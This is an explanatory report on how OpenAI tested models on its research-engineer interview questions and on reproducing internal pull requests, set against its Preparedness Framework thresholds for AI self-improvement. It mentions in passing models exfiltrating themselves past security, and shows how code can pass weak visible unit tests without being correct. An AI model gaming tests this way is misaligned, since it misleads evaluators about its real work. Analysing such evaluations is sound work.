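# How AI developers tested models on research-engineer interviews and real internal code changes, 2024 to 2026

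## What the two tests were meant to detect

OpenAI employs research engineers to write the code it uses to build and study its AI models. By September 2024, it was testing whether the models could do this work themselves. Two of its tests closely imitate the job. In the interview test, a model answers 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from the company's own research-engineer interviews. In the pull-request test, which OpenAI first reported in January 2025, a model works inside one of the company's internal codebases and has to reproduce a change an employee made.

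OpenAI published the results in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its safety and capability tests. The card for its o1-preview and o1-mini models (OpenAI, 2024) covers how often the models produced forbidden content, how well they resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), how often they made things up, and what outside testers found when they looked for problems. It also covers tests for catastrophic risk, which include the hiring exam and the other engineering tests.

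### The work of a research engineer

A research engineer writes and runs the code for machine-learning experiments and for training, the process in which a model learns from data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more recent tests that illustrate this work. One set of tasks consists of real bugs in research experiments, which took experienced staff hours or days to fix. In another, the model writes kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. In a third, the model reworks the training code of a small language model so that the small model reaches a target score sooner. Such work determines how fast research moves, because a bug in an experiment wastes computing time and delays the result.

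Engineers who share a codebase usually make changes in a separate copy, called a branch, and then submit them as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. A PR can correct a single line or add a feature that touches dozens of files. A company's old PRs can serve as ready-made test questions for a model because they record the code before each change and the code that a competent person then wrote.

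Developers can mark a model's answers with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as required. If a function should return the average of a list of numbers, a unit test might give it 2, 4 and 9 and check that it returns 5. Engineers write unit tests so that later changes don't break earlier work without anyone noticing. The tests are also useful for marking AI-written code because a computer can run them repeatedly without a human grader. In the pull-request test, only hidden unit tests count, which the model cannot see while it works.

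### Why a developer would test for this job

Developers test whether a model can do the work of the people who build models because that ability could create a feedback loop. The developer could use the model to build the next one faster, and the next one may be better still at the same work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, calls the extreme case an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself as a result, and keeps accelerating out of control. OpenAI was concerned that a burst of new capabilities could come faster than people could anticipate or react to.

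The loop can do damage well short of that extreme. Safety testing, security work and setting rules for a model's use all take time, and developers have less of it when new generations of models arrive faster. OpenAI hoped that a test showing how close models are to doing an engineer's job would serve as an early warning.

OpenAI wants to build the capability it is warning about, so it is not a neutral observer. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, its policy statement of September 2026, lists three main goals for the company, the first of which includes building an automated AI researcher. In the same month, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company estimated AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. The same test score can therefore count as a warning to OpenAI's safety staff and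 as a milestone to its research staff. This doesn't make the tests dishonest, but it could have affected how the company interpreted the results.

### Model autonomy, 2023 to 2025

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses test results to decide whether it may release a model or continue developing it. The December 2023 version covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. It would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated High or lower.

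Model autonomy covered things a model might do without a person directing it, such as acquiring money or computing power, copying itself to other machines, and carrying out AI research. A model at the Low level could take single steps on explicit instruction. A model could reach Medium by stringing actions together and acquiring resources, for instance by starting up a rented cloud server or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. It could also reach Medium by carrying out "well-specified coding tasks on a standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository" (a repository is where a project keeps its code).

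To reach High, a model had to manage open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a codebase in production use, and the tasks had to amount to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request that trains a new model on varied data to make it better at editing codebases, using the company's internal tools and documentation. OpenAI reasoned that a model that could do this would speed up AI research immediately, though it could not yet sustain a series of improvements. Critical covered models that could survive and replicate on their own, exfiltrate themselves past existing security, or do AI research with no human help, such as finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the computing power.

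The interview test roughly matches OpenAI's definition of Medium, and the pull-request test roughly matches its definition of High. Interview problems are short, self-contained and well specified, much like the coding tasks in the Medium definition. The pull-request test uses the kind of codebase that the High definition describes, but the match is looser because the test gives the model a written description of the change to make. The pull request in OpenAI's example is open-ended, and much of the work is deciding what to change. Even a perfect score would therefore have been evidence for a High rating, not proof of one. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative at this stage.

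### AI self-improvement, from April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the revision was the first since the framework appeared, and that it dropped the distinction between Low and Medium so the company could concentrate on whether a model had reached High or Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also split up model autonomy. The abilities to act for long stretches without direction and to survive and replicate became "Research Categories", which the company would study but not yet treat as formal triggers. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category" of its own, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI separated self-improvement because it carries a distinct danger, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, and because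 it needs different tests from the other two abilities.

A capability qualifies for tracking only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it with tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The engineering tests therefore helped justify having the category.

A model reaches the High threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers' baseline in 2024. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as tools improve. Help from a tool that did not exist in 2024 still counts, even if staff in 2026 take it for granted. The definition contains no number, and "highly performant" is open to interpretation, but it does use a research engineer as the unit of measurement. The interview test and the pull-request test already existed when OpenAI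 wrote the definition, so the wording was fitted to the tests.

The 2025 wording also changed the definition of High from what a model can do, which a test can sample, to what having the model does for a whole company of researchers. That effect depends on how much of their time goes into engineering, how often they must check the model's work, and what else holds them up, so no score on a set of coding tasks translates directly into it.

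To reach the Critical threshold, a model must be capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators would be a sign of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could appear before the pace of research changes. The lagging indicator is that the model brings about a generational improvement, on the scale of the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that rate for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

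At High, the only measure OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is stronger security controls, although a High rating in any tracked category also requires the company to report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The company presented High as a point for getting ready, when self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and the large investments in safety research and security that Critical would require need to be well under way.

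These definitions still appear to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) applied the Critical definition for cybersecurity in almost exactly the words of the 2025 version, which differ from those of 2023. Less than two weeks later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework to suit more capable models, but the company did not publish new thresholds with the announcement. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra still has a section on AI self-improvement, where OpenAI compares the model's score on debugging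 research experiments with an "indicative threshold" for High.

### The scores of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the revised framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced the revision, described the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". The system card for the new models gives a first look at how mature the self-improvement evaluations were.

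OpenAI (2025) listed five evaluations under that heading in the card. It said the interview test measured basic machine-learning expertise over a short horizon, and the pull-request test measured performance on real-world machine-learning research tasks. OpenAI said it intended the pull-request test to track progress towards models that can "automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer".

SWE-bench Verified, another of the five, falls between the two in realism. It is a public benchmark whose tasks are real issues, such as bug reports, from public code projects. The model gets the project's code and the text of the issue, and its fix must pass unit tests that it does not see.

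o3 scored nearly perfectly on the 18 coding problems, which OpenAI uses to interview job candidates, and OpenAI remarked that the test seemed to be saturated, meaning it was now too easy to tell models apart. But on the pull-request test, o3 reproduced 44% of the changes that OpenAI employees had actually made, which was the best result any OpenAI model had achieved.

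## The interview test and how it became too easy

OpenAI compiled the interview test's 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from an internal question bank. A candidate can solve each coding problem without reading any other code. OpenAI presented the test as a measure of whether a model could pass its research-engineer interviews, but gave no pass mark.

### Majority votes on the multiple-choice questions

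OpenAI scored the multiple-choice questions by consensus@32. The model answers each question 32 times, and OpenAI marks only its most common answer.

Voting removes most of the luck. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. In a vote over 32 tries, the right answer wins outright about 84% of the time. If the model instead picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one wins outright only about 9% of the time. A model therefore loses marks mainly on questions it usually gets wrong, and few for occasional mistakes.

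### 128 attempts at a coding problem

In September 2024 OpenAI scored the coding problems in two ways. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. OpenAI justified pass@128 by pointing out that the interview problems include their unit tests. A model can write 128 programs, run the tests on each one itself and submit one that passes.

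If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance that all 128 attempts fail is 0.98^128, or about 7.5%, so it solves the problem at least once about 92% of the time. A model that works once in fifty tries is nearly as good as a reliable one when a machine can check each result and retry at almost no cost, though it is useless to an engineer who needs an answer immediately.

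A model's pass@k on a set of problems is its average pass@k across them. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@128. A model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@128 of almost 100%. A model that always solves nine of the 18 problems and never solves the other nine scores 50% on both. Pass@128 measures how many problems a model can solve, and pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

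OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 95% on the company's research coding interview when it had 100 attempts at each problem. Little room for improvement remained on this generous measure even before OpenAI tested its first reasoning models on the problems. If every problem had been equally hard, a success rate of 3% per attempt would have been enough to score 95%. Later models could improve mostly by getting the answer right the first time.

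OpenAI's case for pass@128 depends on the model being able to see the tests. If it can't, it may have a correct program among its 128 and no way to identify it. In the card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) explained that it used pass@1 as its main measure for SWE-bench Verified because that benchmark's tests, like those of the pull-request test, are hidden.

Visible tests also have a weakness. If the only test of an averaging function uses the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a function that always returns 5 will pass. A candidate who submitted it would have to explain it to an interviewer, but an automated grader would accept it. Good tests use enough cases to make this difficult, and OpenAI reported no cheating of this kind on the interview problems. Still, some programs selected because they pass the tests may be wrong.

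### How much 18 problems can show

Each of the 18 coding problems is worth 5.6 percentage points, so a model that solved 16 would score 89% and one that solved 17 would score 94%. o3-mini scored 92%, which falls between these, so OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts at each problem.

Averaging makes the score look more precise than it is, because there are still only 18 problems. The standard error roughly measures how far a score would move if OpenAI drew a new set of similar problems. For a score p on n problems, each marked once as right or wrong, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. On 18 problems, this is about 6 points at a score of 92% and almost 10 at 79%. Several attempts per problem would lower these figures somewhat.

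OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. OpenAI calculated them with a bootstrap, which redraws at random from the attempts a model has already made and recalculates the score each time. The problems stay fixed, so the intervals show how much the score might change if the model attempted the same 18 problems again, not how it would do on 18 others. OpenAI warned that the method can understate the uncertainty for very small datasets, and that the intervals can be too tight when a model has made few attempts at a problem it almost always or almost never passes. A model with a nearly perfect score has passed most problems on every attempt. If it passed a problem four times out of four, every redraw also gives four passes, and the calculation treats a fifth pass as certain.

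### The scores from 2024 to April 2025

The table lists the scores in the order of the cards. Several cards give scores for more than one version of a model. OpenAI tested versions from before safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know the most a model could do.

| Card | Model | Multiple choice (consensus@32) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
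| GPT-4o card, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 95% (pass@100) |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 59.8% | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 73.7% before safety training, 77.3% after | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 80.4% before safety training, 76.8% after | 15 points above GPT-4o (pass@1, before safety training) |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | same as o1 (80%) | 92% (pass@1) |
| February 2025 | deep research | 78% | 79% |
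| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 80% | 79% |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | similar to o1 | near-perfect |

OpenAI has since replaced every model in the table. Deep research was an agent that searched the web and wrote long reports, and its scores are for the version with web access. OpenAI compared the coding scores of deep research and GPT-4.5 directly with o3-mini's 92%, so they are presumably pass@1 as well.

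The coding scores did not rise steadily. o3-mini scored 13 points higher than deep research, a later system that beat it on SWE-bench Verified by 68% to 61%. The 13-point gap is a little over two interview problems, and its standard error would be about 12 points if the two scores were independent, so it could easily be chance. The comparison is somewhat firmer because both models faced the same problems, but the test was too small to rank models this close.

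Small differences in the multiple-choice scores from September 2024 are also probably noise. After safety training, o1-preview got three or four fewer questions right than before, while o1-mini got three or four more right. A real effect of safety training on knowledge of machine learning would be unlikely to reverse between two models of the same family. The rise from 58 questions right for GPT-4o to 78 for o1-preview before safety training is far too large to be noise.

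By April 2025, the versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI intended to release all scored nearly perfectly on the coding problems, so OpenAI called the test saturated. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it can't show whether a strong one has improved, which is what OpenAI needed from an early warning.

### Why the multiple-choice scores stopped near 80%

OpenAI's remark about saturation applied only to the coding problems. Multiple-choice scores stopped rising at about 80%. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4.5 card that o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 had all scored 80%, and two months later it found that o3 and o4-mini scored about the same as every model since o1. Each new model therefore still got about 19 of the 97 questions wrong.

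Bad questions could produce this pattern. If the answer key is wrong, or if two of the options are defensible, better reasoning doesn't help a model and may even lead it to an answer that is marked wrong. OpenAI had already made SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench marked some correct solutions as wrong and described some problems too vaguely to solve. It did not report a similar check of the interview questions.

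The multiple-choice questions may also have required knowledge that the models lacked. A coding problem that comes with its tests contains most of what a model needs to solve it, but a multiple-choice question may depend on experience, such as knowing which of several plausible faults usually causes a training run to fail, or on practices particular to OpenAI. If the models lacked such knowledge, it was not easy to find online. OpenAI tested deep research with and without web access, and access raised its multiple-choice score by only 2 points, or about two questions.

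Bad questions seem the most likely cause, since models as different as o3-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-4.5 (not one of the o-series reasoning models) stopped at the same score. Random mistakes are a poor explanation because the majority vote removes most of them.

OpenAI did not publish a list of the questions each model missed, which would do much to explain why o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 all missed 19. If they missed the same 19, the questions were probably faulty or the models shared a weakness. Different sets of 19 would mean that the questions were answerable and the matching totals were a coincidence. OpenAI also did not publish a sample question or the number of options per question, which is needed to calculate what a model would score by guessing.

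OpenAI also gave no human score for the interview test. For a biology test in the deep research card, it had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the questions for comparison with the models. The obvious comparison group for the interview test was the people who apply to OpenAI. The models had reached the level of a successful candidate by late 2024 if the engineers OpenAI hires typically score 80% on the interview questions, but they were still missing something OpenAI looks for if those engineers typically score 95%.

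### Leaked questions and one-hour problems

Interview questions are hard to keep secret because every candidate who sees one can repeat it. OpenAI considered both halves of the test uncontaminated, meaning models had not had access to the answers, but acknowledged that some of its technical interview questions might have leaked online.

If a question leaked, a model could look it up during the test or could have learned the answer earlier from a web page in its training data. OpenAI's comparison of deep research with and without web access tests only the first possibility. Web access added 2 points on multiple choice and lowered the coding score, so the model does not seem to have been looking up solutions as it worked. The comparison could not have detected answers learned in training, because they would have helped the model equally in both conditions.

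Even a small leak would matter for the coding problems, because one memorized solution could raise a model's score by as much as 5.6 points. A leak is unlikely to explain the whole rise to near-perfect scores, since most of the 18 problems would have had to leak. The plateau in multiple-choice scores is also mild evidence against a large leak, because those scores should have crept up as newer models trained on newer web pages containing the questions.

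OpenAI repeated a more basic caveat about the results in every card from September 2024 to April 2025, in nearly the same words. The interview questions measure tasks of about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, so strong interview scores do not necessarily mean that a model can handle longer work. Companies accept the same limitation when they interview people, but they can also look at a candidate's past projects and assume that someone who solves a one-hour problem can keep working the next day, an assumption OpenAI had no grounds to make about a model.

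### The test's weight in OpenAI's ratings, and its last appearance

The interview scores seem to have had little effect on OpenAI's ratings of its models. Its September 2024 system card said that frontier models "excel at self-contained ML challenges" but rated o1-preview and o1-mini Low for model autonomy. o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium, and OpenAI attributed the higher rating to the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified.

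In the two cards of February 2025, deep research and GPT-4.5 tied at 79% on the coding problems, and GPT-4.5 was 2 points ahead on multiple choice. The interview test alone would have given OpenAI no reason to rate them differently, but it rated deep research Medium for autonomy and GPT-4.5 Low. On SWE-bench Verified, deep research had scored 68% and GPT-4.5 38%.

OpenAI was still using the interview test at least three months after its remark about saturation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, covers a model that combines web research with control of a browser and a command line. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website, lists the research-engineer interview questions and the pull-request test among that model's autonomy tests. The system card appears to be the last to include the interview test.

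The interview test came first among the tests of autonomy or self-improvement in every card from September 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI put the pull-request test first in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model. By GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI listed three tests of self-improvement, none of which was the interview test.

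## The pull-request test and its first results

The pull-request test first appeared in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* in January 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) had listed four tests of o1's autonomy: the interview test, SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, and practical chores such as opening a cloud account and renting a machine. The pull-request test resembled SWE-bench Verified but used OpenAI's private code.

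### One run, step by step

The cards contain no sample task, so the following example is an invention.

Suppose OpenAI has a program that trains models and varies the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training. The rate climbs from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps and then slowly falls. Long training runs sometimes crash, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can restart. An employee notices that after a restart the model continues from the checkpoint, but the learning rate begins again at zero. If a run crashes at step 50,000, the model therefore learns almost nothing for a while after the restart, and then changes more at each step than it should so late in training. The employee edits three files so that the program saves the step count with each checkpoint, and colleagues approve the pull request.

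To turn this into a test, OpenAI restores a copy of the codebase to its state just before the change, with the fault still in it. A person then writes a prompt describing what has to change. In this example, they might write that the learning rate must continue from where it stopped and that checkpoints saved before the change must still load.

The model then works through a harness, software that runs its commands and returns the results. The harness gives it command-line tools and Python. In the example, the model might search for every file that mentions checkpoints, read the code that saves and loads them, edit that code, and run a short training job to see whether the learning rate now carries over.

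When the model has finished, the hidden tests run. One might train a tiny model for 100 steps, restart it from a checkpoint, and compare the learning rate at step 101 with that of an uninterrupted run. Another might load an old checkpoint that contains no step count, and a third might check that a new run still starts from zero. The attempt counts as a success only if every test passes, so a fix that repairs the restart but crashes on old checkpoints gets no credit.

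This all-or-nothing rule lowers scores. If a task had four tests and a model passed each one 80% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). Real tests are less independent, because a model that misreads the code tends to fail several at once. PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate published AI research, gives partial credit instead, and OpenAI split its 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded items. The all-or-nothing rule suits pull requests, because a colleague would not merge a change that breaks every old checkpoint.

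A model "reproduces" a change if its code passes the tests, even if that code differs from the employee's. The score therefore depends partly on how well the tests capture the purpose of the employee's change.

People wrote the prompts, the tests, and what OpenAI called "hints". The cards don't explain what the hints were or whether the model saw them. If the hints were pointers in the prompt, such as which file to start with, the tasks were easier than the procedure alone suggests.

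### The scores from January to April 2025

o3-mini scored 0% in January. In April, OpenAI reported 39% for o4-mini and 44% for o3. For the models it tested in between, the company's text gives margins, not scores. OpenAI's *deep research system card* puts deep research 30 points above o1, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* puts it 35 points above GPT-4.5. (OpenAI wrote "30%" and "35%" but evidently meant points. In the same way, it called deep research's 68% on SWE-bench Verified a 20% uplift over o1, which had scored 48%.)

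These margins imply that deep research scored between 35% and 44%, o1 between 5% and 14%, and GPT-4.5 between 0% and 9%, give or take a point for rounding. The lower bounds follow from the fact that GPT-4.5 can't have scored below zero. The upper bounds assume that deep research didn't beat o3's 44% in April, which OpenAI called the highest result on the test.

| Model | Result in OpenAI's text | Implied score |
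|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 points below deep research | 5–14% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% |
| deep research, without web access | 30 points above o1, 35 above GPT-4.5 | 35–44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 35 points below deep research | 0–9% |
| o4-mini | 39% | 39% |
| o3 | 44% | 44% |

Like the interview scores, these scores belong to models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The biggest gain was from o1 to deep research. OpenAI published their cards less than three months apart, and in that time its best model went from reproducing roughly one change in ten to roughly two in five. o3 then added at most 9 points.

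The ranking is very different from the one on the interview coding problems, where o3-mini had beaten both deep research and GPT-4.5.

### Why o3-mini scored zero

o3-mini did well on OpenAI's other programming tests, scoring 92% on the interview problems and 61% on SWE-bench Verified. But it scored 0% on the pull-request test both before and after safety training, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

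The explanation is that a model produces only text and relies on the harness to run commands. To run one, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input. The harness finds these requests, carries them out and adds the results to the conversation. If a request names a tool that doesn't exist, the harness has nothing to run, and the files stay unchanged.

OpenAI found that o3-mini often tried to call a tool for bash, a command language common on Linux machines. No such tool existed, and the model was supposed to use Python. It kept making this mistake despite several examples of the right format and feedback that its calls were wrong. The failed calls also made the conversations long, which OpenAI thought had probably hurt the model's performance further. The company suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for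 tools.

Bash was a reasonable guess, and the mistake was easy to correct because a line or two of Python can run a bash command. An engineer would have switched to Python after the first few error messages.

A model's chance of success on this test is the product of two others:

P(success) = P(uses the tools properly) × P(makes the change correctly, if it uses the tools properly)

A model that rarely uses its tools properly will score close to zero, however well it can write the changes. o3-mini's score is therefore very weak evidence of how many of the changes it could have written. It is still some evidence, because OpenAI wrote that the model "often" called the missing tool, not that it always did, and o3-mini failed in any runs where it used Python properly.

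Other results in the same card suggest that the trouble was specific to this setup. On the practical tasks, o3-mini called Python through a simple harness that OpenAI had written for o1, and it had the highest success rate of any model on several of them. The choice of harness could also make a difference of about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, where o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, a publicly available harness, and 61% with an internal one that OpenAI designed for editing and debugging files, although the 61% comes from a slightly different version of the model.

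o1 is probably the best guide to what o3-mini would have scored with tools it could use. o3-mini was better at the interview problems, while o1 was better at SWE-bench Verified when both used Agentless, by 48% to 39%. Since o1 reproduced 5% to 14% of the pull requests, a score in that region seems plausible for o3-mini.

The zero shows that the model was useless as an engineer's assistant in that harness, but it has much less value as an early warning. A developer can fix a problem with tool formats by rewriting the harness or training the model a little more, and whatever ability the problem was hiding then appears all at once.

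Between January and April, scores on the pull-request test rose from zero for o3-mini to 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini, the next small reasoning model. OpenAI noted that both new models were better than o3-mini at following instructions and using tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where o3-mini already had a working harness, the best version of o3 scored 71%, only 10 points more than o3-mini. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that better tool use accounted for a good part of the 44-point rise on the pull-request test. Measuring progress from o3-mini's zero would therefore have overestimated how fast the models were improving as programmers.

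OpenAI still treated the zero as evidence about ability. In its summary for o3-mini, it wrote that the model performed poorly on tests of real-world research skills and therefore seemed to lack the open-ended research capabilities needed for a High rating. The pull-request test was one of those tests, even though OpenAI blamed the score on tool formats a few pages later. Other results also supported the conclusion. For example, with ten attempts at each Kaggle competition, o3-mini's medal rate was at least 10 percentage points lower than o1-preview's.

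OpenAI gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for not rating deep research High. By then the score on the pull-request test had risen from zero to at least 35%. The company didn't say what score it would have considered good.

### Corrected grading and no web access

In February 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the test had graded a minority of its tasks incorrectly. OpenAI had fixed the fault for o3-mini and later models but left the older scores of o1 and GPT-4o unchanged. It estimated that the corrected grading might raise those scores by 1 to 5 points, and did not consider the effect significant.

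The effect on o1 could be proportionally large. Five more points would raise a score of 14% by about a third and double a score of 5%. Deep research's lead over o1 would shrink from 30 points to 25, but the order of the models would stay the same. The fault can't explain o3-mini's score of zero, because the fix covered that model.

OpenAI wrote that it took the older scores from its previous system cards. The o1 card doesn't include the pull-request test, so the o1 score presumably comes from the comparison in the o3-mini card.

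OpenAI did not give models web access for this test because it worried that its internal code could leak onto the internet, for example if a model pasted a line of it into a search engine. Deep research therefore took the test without web browsing, its main tool. Other models were also limited, because they could not look up how a software library works as an engineer can.

The ban also makes the scores easier to trust, because looking up answers can raise a model's score. When deep research could browse, it solved 29.6% of the professional-level puzzles in a set of public hacking puzzles. The figure fell to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had come across hints or solutions online. OpenAI considered the pull-request tasks uncontaminated because its internal codebase is not accessible from the internet.

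Models could still have learned the answers in training if OpenAI had trained them on its own code. OpenAI described keeping test questions and answers out of the training data as an important precaution, but gave no details of how it did this for the pull-request test.

OpenAI also cautioned that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness, or more effort to bring out what a model can do, might raise the scores substantially. o3-mini is a clear example. Someone else had already chosen and described each change, so o3's 44% score doesn't mean that it could do at least 44% of a research engineer's job.

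### What OpenAI did not disclose

None of the cards from January to April 2025 gives the number of tasks in the pull-request test. The April card lists the test in the same table as SWE-bench Verified but gives a number only for SWE-bench Verified, 477. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published that August, also describes the test without giving the number. The contents list of the later GPT-5.2-Codex card gives the number of tasks for two other self-improvement tests, 30 and 10, but not for this one. OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep the tasks secret, since they contain its private code, but that reason hardly applies to the number of tasks.

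Without the number of tasks, no one outside OpenAI can calculate an error bar. A score of 44% would have a standard error of about 7 points with 50 tasks, 3.5 points with 200 and 1.8 points with 800. If the scores of o3 and o4-mini were independent, it would take almost 800 tasks for the 5-point gap between them to be twice its standard error. Because both models faced the same tasks, somewhat fewer would be enough.

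The published scores don't narrow down the number of tasks much. Eight successes out of 18 round to 44%, and seven out of 18 round to 39%, so the difference between o3 and o4-mini could in principle be one task. Deep research's 30-point lead over o1 is much less likely to be due to chance, because even with only 50 tasks it would be almost four times its standard error.

OpenAI also didn't give the number of attempts at each pull-request task. On SWE-bench Verified, it averaged four attempts per task for models that used its internal harness. The pull-request scores are presumably pass@1, but the cards don't confirm this. They also don't mention a limit on how long a model could work, although the o3-mini card gives limits for other tests: 60 rounds of tool use for each attempt at a hacking puzzle, and usually 24 hours for a Kaggle competition.

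OpenAI also didn't say how long the tasks would take a person, though it had done so for the interview questions. Reproducing 44% of the changes would have been remarkable in April 2025 if each had taken an employee a week, but modest if each had taken 20 minutes. A breakdown by length would have shown whether o3 succeeded mainly on the quick ones.

OpenAI wrote that it took the tasks directly from internal pull requests, but did not say how it chose them or which codebases and years they came from. The cards describe the test as one of "real world ML research tasks", but engineers at an AI company also submit pull requests for websites, billing systems and internal tools. Some selection was unavoidable because each task had to be a change that a person could describe in a prompt and unit tests could check. A change that shows its benefit only after a week of training would be hard to include.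 These requirements probably favoured small, well-defined changes, unless OpenAI deliberately looked for difficult ones.

Finally, the cards give no human score. An employee completed each change, but that employee chose the approach and probably knew the codebase well. A fairer comparison would be a second OpenAI engineer who receives only the prompt and the old code and faces the same hidden tests. o3's success rate would be less than half that of such engineers if they succeeded 95% of the time, but almost three-quarters of theirs if vague prompts and overly strict tests held them to 60%.

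## Why a model could pass the interview and fail the real change

Both tests ask for working code, but the model writes it under very different conditions. OpenAI never changed one condition while holding the others fixed. SWE-bench Verified helps separate the effects of these conditions because it falls between the two tests, with a real codebase and hidden tests but public code.

| | Interview coding problems | SWE-bench Verified | Pull-request test |
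|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person | about an hour | under 15 minutes to over 4 hours | undisclosed |
| Existing code to read | none | a public project | a private OpenAI codebase |
| Instructions | a self-contained problem | the text of a real issue | a description written for the test |
| Tests | visible | hidden | hidden |
| Attempts that count | one, from January 2025 | one | presumably one |
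| Need for tools | small | large | large |
| Similar material online | probably plenty | the project itself | little |

The evidence suggests that o3's failures came mainly from the unfamiliar code and the hidden tests, while o3-mini scored zero because it had trouble with tools. Length also matters, but it can't explain the interview scores.

GPT-4o's 95% on the interview problems was inflated by allowing 100 attempts at each. But the number of attempts can't explain the 31-point gap between o3-mini's 92% on those problems and its 61% on SWE-bench Verified, because both are single-attempt scores.

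### SWE-bench Verified as the middle step

The table below puts the three scores side by side. The ranges are the ones implied by the margins OpenAI published.

| Model | Interview coding | SWE-bench Verified | Pull-request test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 79% | 38% | 0–9% |
| o1 | below 92% | 48% | 5–14% |
| o3-mini | 92% | 61% with tools, 39% without | 0% |
| deep research | 79% | 68% | 35–44% |
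| o3 | near-perfect | 71% | 44% |

o3 lost a little under 30 points between the interview problems and SWE-bench Verified, and another 27 between SWE-bench Verified and the pull requests. The secrecy of OpenAI's code therefore can't account for the whole difference, because about half of it had already appeared on public code.

It's unclear from the scores which feature of SWE-bench Verified caused the first drop, because the benchmark adds a codebase, hidden tests and the need for tools all at once. The second drop could be because OpenAI's code is private, but its pull requests may also be larger than the SWE-bench issues or need more knowledge of machine learning. The models also differ, since the 71% is from a version of o3 that OpenAI trained to be helpful without refusing requests, and the 44% is from the version it intended to release.

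GPT-4.5 and deep research are a more informative pair because they tied on the interview coding problems, but deep research was at least 30 points ahead on both of the other tests. The interview problems barely measured whatever made deep research so much better at changing real code.

### How much length explains

OpenAI cautioned that the interview test uses problems that take about an hour, while real research takes months. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a method that can be used to check how much of the difference in results is explained by task length.

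In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled professionals on software tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task, or used an estimate where it had no usable times. One task of just under an hour was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster on a graphics chip. METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

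p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

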